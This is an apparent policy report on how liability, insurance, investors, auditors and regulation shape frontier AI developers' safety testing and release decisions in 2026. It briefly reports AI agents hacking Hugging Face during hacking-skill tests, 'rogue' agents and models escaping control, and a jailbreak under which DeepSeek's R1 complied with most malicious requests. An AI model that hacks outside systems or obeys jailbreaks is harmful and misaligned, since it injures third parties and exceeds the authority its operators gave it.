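| Feature | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed and shared | Six general codes | Minimum standards due by January 31, 2027 |
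| Inspection | Shared teams, including staff from other companies | None by outsiders | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who learns the results | Chief executives of the other companies | Mainly the company and the association | The company's own board committee |
| Penalty for poor results | Peer pressure and higher insurance premiums | None in practice | None stated |
| Regulator behind it | Licenses plants and can close them | Enforces pollution and safety laws | No federal licensing; state and EU laws apply |

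The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by requiring an outside auditor, but is otherwise closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and its rivals will not learn the audit results. No insurer has to charge a badly run developer more, and no federal regulator can shut one down as the Commission did Peach Bottom.

The Accord could also make reputation less effective. Anthropic and xAI both signed, although the Future of Life Institute's panel had graded them C+ and F two months earlier. If customers treat a signature as a sign of safety, the two companies look more alike than before, and xAI has gained more from signing. The companies could reverse this effect without a law by agreeing to require the auditors to use one standard and publish a grade for each company.

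## Customers, investors, insurers and courts

Bad publicity makes a developer more careful only if it hurts the company. Customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, insurers can refuse cover, and people whom a model harms can sue. The Trump administration is counting on the courts in particular. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. If they are right, the public would lose little from the repeal of a safety rule, because developers would still have to pay for the harm they cause.

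### What customers pay for

A business that buys access to a model mostly negotiates over risks to itself. It wants the service to stay up, its data to remain confidential, and the developer to pay if a copyright owner sues over the output. Many buyers also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a supplier protects data. Standard terms usually cap the developer's liability to a customer, often at about what the customer paid in the past year.

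Customers care about harm to other people when they could be liable for it. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot invented for a passenger, so an airline has a reason to ask how often a model makes things up. A company that deploys an AI agent has a similar reason to ask whether the agent might break into a supplier's computers.

A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against other people's misuse of the same model. A retailer gains almost nothing from the classifiers that stop someone else from using Claude Fable 5 to attack a hospital, and it loses a little whenever they block its own harmless coding requests. thezvi also lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. Retaining data helps a developer look for misuse, but a customer with confidential documents may prefer a rival that deletes them.

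A large customer could insist on more. Two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Their contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether either has asked for anything beyond reliability and security. Anthropic warned investors that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after deployment, so even a determined buyer would miss some dangers.

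The federal government could use its purchasing power to protect outsiders. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would have NIST write security standards for AI agents within a year. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

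Officials have also used that power against a cautious developer. The Pentagon applied its supply chain label to Anthropic after the company refused to allow its tools in certain offensive operations, according to a Politico report cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic now tells investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to unfavorable treatment in government procurement.

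### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's prospectus shows how selling shares to the public gives a developer conflicting incentives. The company devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, Boston 25 News reports.

American securities law gives Anthropic a reason to be frank. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contains a materially false statement or omits a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A company can also face legal action for describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. A listed developer therefore has a stronger reason than a private developer to disclose a serious incident, if the incident could affect its share price.

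But warning investors about a risk also gives a company a legal defense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. The warning would make it hard for shareholders to claim after an accident that they were not told of the risk, but it does not commit Anthropic to test its models for longer.

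The pressure to grow comes partly from fixed costs. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but it has committed in advance to buying much of its computing power. The New Republic puts these commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of it noncancelable, and thezvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If its costs stayed the same, losing 11 percent of that revenue would eliminate its adjusted operating profit. In the release-date model, such commitments raise c, the cost of a week's delay, because the company keeps paying for computers while it waits to sell the product.

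Anthropic does not have to hurry to survive, however. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover more than two years of costs at the third-quarter rate without any revenue. Its plans put more pressure on it to move quickly. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic intends to have AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors are therefore funding this work, which Representative Trahan wants developers to disclose and have audited.

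Public shareholders have little direct say in launch decisions. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary questions, and a trust with no financial stake will elect most of the board. Public shareholders cannot remove the managers for pausing or rushing a launch.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so outsiders harmed by Claude cannot sue on that basis.

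Some investors have a financial reason to care about harm to people outside the developer. A fund that owns shares in most large companies would lose money if an AI-assisted cyberattack hit its other holdings, so it should want every developer to be more careful than the developer would otherwise choose to be. At Anthropic, such a fund can do little more than try to persuade, because of the founders' majority. The jump in the company's share price on November 30 had too many possible causes to show whether investors value caution.

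### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers can make companies safer by charging careless ones more and by inspecting them, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. But to set a premium, insurers need a record of past losses and some confidence that future losses won't all happen at once, and they have little of either for AI.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one fault hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the $1 billion payout would bankrupt a small insurer.

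Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not the failure of a widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses could pile up across different types of insurance.

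Insurers have started to protect themselves. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording that most American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI:

- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.
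- A narrower form, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- Another applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out, however, that the standard exclusion is optional and that many traditional policies still pay for AI losses.

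Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, as quoted in The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, also applies to claims arising from AI's development. An exclusion can make a company more careful, because it has to bear its own losses. But the company also loses an insurer that might have inspected it, and its victims lose a source of compensation.

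A few insurers, by contrast, are selling cover specifically for AI. AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, has joined with the American accountants' professional body to offer a SOC 2 examination alongside technical tests of a company's agents, with new tests every quarter (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An insurer that sees the results can charge less to cover a safer agent. But the cover may be narrow. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies insure only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most large language models.

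None of this covers the worst cases. Anthropic says in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either.

### Liability or regulation

The standard analysis of when lawsuits can replace safety rules comes from the economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Both methods are meant to make a company take account of harm to others. A rule tells it what to do beforehand, while liability makes it pay afterward. Shavell compared them on four points:

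1. **Knowledge.** Liability works better if the company knows more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability fails to deter harm that exceeds the company's assets.
3. **Escape from suit.** Liability also fails if victims cannot identify the company, prove their case or sue in time.
4. **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while regulators must supervise everyone.

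Developers know far more than officials about their own models, which is an argument for relying on liability rather than government-written testing plans. CAISI, with its $15 million budget, could not write a good testing plan for every frontier model. But the developers' advantage is smaller for the most serious dangers. Government testers may know more about biological weapons or foreign hackers, and a developer that has not tested its model for a danger does not know whether the model poses it either.

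Liability gives companies too little reason to be careful when they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, which is an argument for regulation. Some disasters would cost more than even the richest companies own. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, could pay at most 8 percent of that. If victims had a 50 percent chance of proving the company responsible, its expected payment would be at most 4 percent.

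A developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. Hugging Face knows whose agents attacked it, but if criminals steal a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which model helped them, especially if they ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Even when victims can trace the harm, American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. A shop that lost a day's sales because an attack disabled its bank might recover nothing from the developer.

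Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, but the difference is small here because there are so few frontier developers. The Commerce Department expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying with its reporting rule, and a single large lawsuit can easily take more than that.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for the risk of uninsurable disasters before one happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose a failure of control does $10 million of damage, and one such failure in 10,000 would do $1 trillion. The expected damage from the larger disaster is $100 million per failure, so the developer would pay that amount in punitive damages on top of the $10 million, for a total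 of $110 million.

The Hugging Face attack is the sort of near miss Weil has in mind. But a judge would have to decide whether the chance of disaster was one in 10,000 or one in a million, with little evidence for either figure. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and in this example they are ten times as large.

Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. For frontier models, his reasoning suggests leaving ordinary product faults mainly to the courts and using regulation for catastrophic risks. Bessent and Sacks would rely on the courts for both.

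### Suits against chatbot developers

The lawsuits that have gone furthest concern harm to individual users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones, which left other courts without a final ruling to follow.

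The lawsuits seem to have changed the product anyway. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, though criticism from legislators and regulators may also have contributed to that decision.

A suit by the parents of Adam Raine bears more directly on release timing. They sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide and alleged that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. A lawsuit lets plaintiffs demand internal emails and testing records, which outsiders otherwise see only if someone leaks them. A developer that expects a jury to see those records has a reason to give its testers enough time.

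Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. According to aicentral, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because Google's AI search summaries described a state lawsuit against it that did not exist.

In all these cases the victim knows which product was involved. RAND found that American AI litigation has focused on intellectual property. Courts have much less experience with agents that act without instructions. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who must pay when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be, and a developer can argue that the customer's instructions caused the harm.

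Injury suits against AI developers rest mostly on state law. If Congress preempted state AI rules in language broad enough to cover injury claims, it would also block the lawsuits that are supposed to replace those rules. Anyone who supports deregulation because they expect courts to keep developers careful should want any preemption bill to preserve those claims.

### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

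The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI law because the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. It has often applied this rule to privacy and security promises. In 2020, for example, Zoom settled charges that it had misled users about how well it encrypted their calls.

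The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If a developer told the public that it tested whether every major model could help someone make biological weapons, and then released one without the test, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which might be hard if they chose the model for its coding ability. It would also have to overcome clauses in the framework that let the developer change its safeguards when a rival does less. For a first offense, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and the company faces large fines only if it breaks the order.

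Deception law also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that says nothing about its testing has no commitments to break. California's SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. Overriding that law would make it easier for developers to stay silent, so the FTC would have fewer promises to enforce.

The FTC could bring an unfairness case even if the developer had made no promise. It would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh the harm. This test might fit a case in which an agent damaged customers' accounts, but it fits less well when the main victim is a company that never used the product.

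The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said it would examine both deceptive claims and harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC then sent subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. At the start of October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

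Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On October 9 the task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but did not specify what would happen if they didn't. The administration had rejected new rules, so this demand lacked the deadlines and definitions that a written rule would have supplied.

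### Two bills on rogue agents

Federal hacking law is a poor fit for rogue agents because the main offenses depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI did not intend to break into Hugging Face. Members of Congress have proposed two ways to close this gap.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. A company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put "reasonable safeguards" in place. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop violations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

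The phrase "had reason to know" matters because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing whether its agent could hack. In a case like Hugging Face, the developer plainly knew, since it was testing the agents' hacking skills. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a court might look to other developers' published practices to decide.

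Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This would help victims who have no contract with the developer, because liability caps and other contract terms protect the developer mainly against its own customers. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) groups the act with another bill as ways to make companies liable for hacking by AI agents.

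Both proposals would increase B, the developer's own loss if something goes wrong, but neither sets a minimum testing time, so the developer would decide how much more testing the larger loss justifies. Both are narrower than the AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. That bill would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems generally, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would include strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit what a company owes, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

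### Who pays the auditor

Customers, investors, insurers and judges cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they need someone they trust to do it. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors but does not define who is qualified, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who points this out, runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements. Her objection is still sound, because without such rules an auditor could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only the easy parts and then issue a favorable report.

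An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much payment matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random subset of 473 plants, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). For the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

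Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and the plants had a regulator that could punish them.

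The Accord's six signatories could copy most of this design by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The companies might resist showing their models to an auditor they had not chosen, but confidentiality agreements could make them less reluctant.

Legislators are working on ways to ensure that auditors are qualified. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, SB 813, one of the auditor laws California enacted in October, involves a state agency in designating independent assessors. A discussion draft described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) would require third-party audits of large frontier developers and let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards. Even approved auditors would have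 a reason to please developers if those developers chose and paid them.

### Which harms developers pay for

Private pressure is strongest when harm happens often, victims can trace it to its source, and the losses are small enough to insure.

| Harm | Who can make the developer pay | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a business's customers false information | The business, by complaining or leaving; people who suffer losses, by suing | Liability caps, and insurance exclusions that leave the business with the loss |
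| An agent hacks a company that identifies it | The victim and state or federal officials | Few precedents on who is responsible |
| One model fault disrupts thousands of businesses | Customers and some other victims | Liability caps, limits on financial claims, and losses too closely linked to insure |
| Criminals use a model to attack strangers | Victims, if they can identify the model | Little evidence, and a criminal who shares the blame |
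| A model helps cause a pandemic or escapes control on a large scale | Survivors, up to what the company is worth | Damage larger than any developer or insurer could cover |

A repeal would therefore matter most for rare disasters, the main subject of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and least for everyday faults, for which developers already lose customers and face lawsuits. As with reputation, repealing disclosure duties could weaken the pressure on developers even where it now works, because insurers, investors and courts depend on the same information.

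## Why smaller developers may decide differently

Lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers restrain a developer only if it has something to lose, and most developers have much less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI. Smaller developers also face fewer rules. The Commerce Department expected its reporting requirement to apply to at most 15 companies, and only six signed the White House Accord, so a typical start-up has not made even a voluntary promise. If small companies test less than large ones, some of the risk from AI comes from developers that neither the old rules nor the new promises cover.

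### Three kinds of smaller developer

Some start-ups build on another company's model. One might sell a legal research tool that runs on Claude. Such a company can launch within days of a new model's release because it relies on the model's developer to test for dangerous abilities and block misuse. It mostly tests whether its own product works. The model's developer can also cut off its access for breaking the terms of use, even if a law is repealed.

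Other companies, such as xAI and Mistral, train their own large models but trail the leaders. These challengers are often well funded. A challenger's new model usually has abilities that the leaders have offered customers for months, so releasing it adds less danger than releasing the first model with those abilities. But a challenger may also be in more of a hurry, which would fit the weak experimental evidence that players who fall behind take more risks.

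Open-weight developers cannot recall a model after releasing it, but they may have less to fear from a mistake because victims will rarely be able to trace the harm to them. However, anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, which makes careless work easier to expose.

A company can belong to more than one group. Mistral and DeepSeek are challengers that publish the weights of many of their models.

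| Kind of developer | Reason to release early | What holds it back | Effect of repealing duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up using another company's model | It has no model to train, and rivals can use the same one | Its customers and the model's developer | None directly, but the model it uses may be less well tested |
| Challenger | It needs to catch up | Its investors' money, and the law if it is large enough | Fewer duties, if it had any |
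| Open-weight developer | Wide use matters more to it than control | Outside testers, and the law if it is large enough | Fewer duties, and any mistake is permanent |

### What size changes in the release decision

Some safety work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose a thorough evaluation for biological and cyber risks costs $2 million. That is 10 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $20 billion.

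A small company also has less to lose in an accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that a person with $30,000 who may owe $100,000 in damages acts as if the damages were $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. In Shavell's model, people whose assets are low enough take no care when the law holds them liable for every accident they cause. Above that level, people with more assets take more care.

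The table applies the formula for the best testing time. As before, the starting risk of serious harm is 10 percent, and each week of testing removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk. The last column shows how much the developer gains by testing for the best length of time, before subtracting the $2 million cost of the evaluation.

| What the developer could lose | Cost of a week's delay | Best testing time | Gain from testing |
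|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $20 million | 6.4 weeks | $191 million |
| $1 billion | $5 million | 6.4 weeks | $48 million |
| $200 million | $5 million | None | None |
| $100 million | $0.2 million | 10.1 weeks | $7.2 million |
| $40 million | $0.2 million | 6.4 weeks | $1.9 million |

The company with $1 billion at stake tests for as long as the one with $4 billion at stake, because delays also cost it a quarter as much. The company with $200 million at stake doesn't test, because a week of delay costs it as much as the first week of testing would save. In this example, testing time depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the cost of delay, so company size alone has no effect.

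The fixed cost of evaluation makes a developer's size matter. The company with $40 million at stake has the same ratio as the largest one, so without that cost it would also test for 6.4 weeks. But testing would save it only $1.9 million, less than the $2 million fixed cost, so it releases the model untested. It would test if the fixed cost fell below $1.9 million. The UK's AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and a government that shared its tests more widely could help very small developers more than a rule could.

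Shavell found that limited assets matter less if courts make companies pay only when they have been careless. Suppose a court treats 6.4 weeks of testing as reasonable care, and each week of delay costs $5 million. A developer with $400 million to lose would test for only 2.8 weeks if it had to pay for every accident. Under the carelessness rule, it would test for the full 6.4 weeks, because that would cost $32 million and free it from liability, compared with an expected cost of $34 million if it tested for 2.8 weeks. A developer with only $200 million to lose would still skip the tests. The rule also requires courts to know what careful testing looks like.

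Limited assets can also lead a company into a business it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. Insurance could correct this, but such a company has little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell (2005) therefore examined rules that set a minimum level of assets or make insurance compulsory. Because so many insurers exclude AI, compulsory insurance could keep a small developer out of the market.

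Later economists found exceptions to Shavell's result. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some people with limited assets spend more on care than richer people do if they are risk-averse enough. *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* (Friehe and Tabbach) finds that care can exceed the ideal level when it costs money. A company bankrupted by an accident would lose its remaining cash anyway, so money spent on prevention effectively costs it slightly less. If the risk of an accident is 10 percent, the discount is only 10 percent, which is unlikely to outweigh the weaker incentive to take care that comes from having little to lose.

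### Time, money and attention

An unprofitable start-up depends on its investors' money. If it has $60 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month, it has a year to raise more or start making a profit. Six weeks of testing would use up more than a tenth of that time. A profitable developer loses sales during a delay but doesn't come closer to running out of cash. The pressure on the start-up to release grows as its money runs down, because each week of delay uses a larger share of the time left and the company has less future business to protect.

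A small developer's investors may not object to a risky early launch. A venture capital fund spreads its money over many start-ups, expects most to fail and earns its return from the few that grow enormously. A launch that might make a company famous or ruin it can be a good bet for the fund, although the founders and the public would lose more if it went wrong.

A release can also make a smaller developer famous quickly. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry when it released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. An established company gains less from this kind of sudden attention because the public already knows its name.

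A small developer attracts little scrutiny before it becomes famous. Journalists read OpenAI's system cards closely and notice when one is missing, but few would notice that a 20-person company had skipped a test. In the reputation model, if a start-up could save $2 million by skipping tests but lose $20 million if exposed, the chance of exposure must be at least 10 percent to deter it. The real chance may well be lower.

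### When a young company is more careful

A small company can also have more reason than a large one to be careful. A start-up that sells an AI tool to five hospitals, each providing a fifth of its revenue, may survive if one leaves after a serious error. But if the hospitals talk to each other, it may lose all five. Losing five customers of that size would have little effect on OpenAI's revenue.

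One such company in the table has $100 million at stake, its entire value, but a week's delay costs it only $200,000 because its customers have signed long contracts and no rival is about to take them. It tests for about ten weeks, longer than the largest developer. However, its tests would focus on errors that hurt hospitals, not on misuse by strangers.

Many small developers also make less dangerous models, so less testing can be reasonable. If the starting risk is 3 percent, the company with $1 billion at stake and a weekly delay cost of $5 million would test for 1.6 weeks instead of 6.4. If leading developers have published test results for models of similar ability, a small developer could use them to judge its own risk without much testing.

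### What founders and investors said at Tech Week

San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 gave some idea of what the start-up business expects from deregulation. The Associated Press found founders and venture capitalists "ebullient" about the White House's position, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). At a crowded event on October 7, founders and funders said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI-powered defense and security systems. Safety was not their main concern. Panelists also praised the government's support for the industry at a meeting in a series organized by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose head advises Trump on science and technology.

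Kyle Stanford, a research director at the data company PitchBook and the only panelist named in the story, pointed to a $1 trillion defense budget, of which $13.5 billion would go to autonomous systems and AI. That spending is a reason to expect higher profits, but it would be just as large if the government also required safety tests.

The story is therefore good evidence of the mood but only weak evidence of how founders will behave. None of the founders it mentions said they would test less or launch sooner. They were also a selected group, since people at Tech Week investment events are seeking or offering investment. Few of them would have been covered by a frontier safety law, so they may have been cheering the absence of future rules more than the removal of existing ones.

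David Robinson, who had recently left a senior position on OpenAI's safety team, said in the same story that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". This may matter more for start-ups, because one that spends six weeks testing a product on one model may find that its competitors have already moved to the next. That makes delay more damaging even for a company that trains no models itself.

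### What smaller developers disclose

The table compares developers' 2025 scores, out of 100, on the transparency index by Wan, Klyman and colleagues with the Future of Life Institute's safety grades from July 2026. If size explained how much companies disclose, small developers should all score lower on the index than the leaders.

| Company | Position | Transparency score | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
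| Anthropic | Leader | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Leader | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | Leader | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | Challenger with open weights | 32 | F |
| Mistral | Challenger, many open weights | 18 | F |
| xAI | Challenger | 14 | F |
| Writer | Smaller US developer, sells to businesses | 72 | Not graded |
| Midjourney | Smaller US developer, sells mainly to consumers | 14 | Not graded |

All three challengers scored below the leaders on both measures, and their size is a poor excuse. SpaceX owns xAI and could afford any evaluation on the market. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so a $2 million evaluation would have cost it about a thousandth of that sum. Fixed costs cannot explain why Mistral had no full safety framework the following summer, or why xAI had no procedure linking failed tests to release decisions.

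The two smaller American companies scored very differently. Writer, which trains language models and sells writing and automation tools to large companies, outscored every leader by a wide margin. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for the lowest score. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that companies selling to businesses disclose more, and it suggests that demanding customers affect disclosure more than company size does. But two companies are too few to be sure, and Writer's high score does not mean that it tests for biological or cyber risks as thoroughly as Anthropic does.

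DeepSeek disclosed more about the safety of its R1 model after peer reviewers asked for more information. Its January 2025 paper on R1 described the training method and the model's scores at length but contained little about safety. The peer-reviewed version, published in the journal *Nature* that September, included a new safety evaluation that rated the model's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's.

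The American government's testers at CAISI reached a harsher conclusion that month, reporting that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models they tested. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, since its mandate includes promoting American AI, and a test of refusals doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are. Still, CAISI could run the test because DeepSeek had published the weights, and outsiders can't examine a closed model from a secretive company as freely.

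### Whom the thresholds exempt

Legislators have mostly tried to leave small companies alone. California's lawmakers wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". To do this, they set one threshold for computing power and another for revenue.

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
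| Has trained one, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a short report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk |
| Has trained one, with annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarize its risk assessments and their results; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |

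The short report must include details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it does not have to include test results. A developer in the middle row could therefore release a frontier model without testing it for dangerous abilities and still comply.

Few companies are likely to train a frontier model while having little revenue, because training is expensive. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in computing time. Companies that can afford this usually have revenue, but one exception is Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. A revenue test would class such a company as small regardless of what it trained.

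A company cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model seems to be exempt, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use itself.

The computing threshold misses some important models. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in September 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. SB 53 states that, in the future, models from smaller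 companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be needed.

The exemptions also limit the effect of deregulation. A start-up below SB 53's threshold has no duties under the law, so repeal could not lead it to test less by removing one. Repeal could still affect the start-up indirectly if the developer of the model it uses tested less or published less.

### Burdens that reach exempt companies

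Start-ups and their investors say that safety rules affect them anyway, and one way is through contracts. In *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new frontier laws, Tam advises businesses to review their agreements with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days will want to hear about problems promptly, so its terms may require customers to report them. Complying with such a clause costs money, but far less than a safety framework and an audit.

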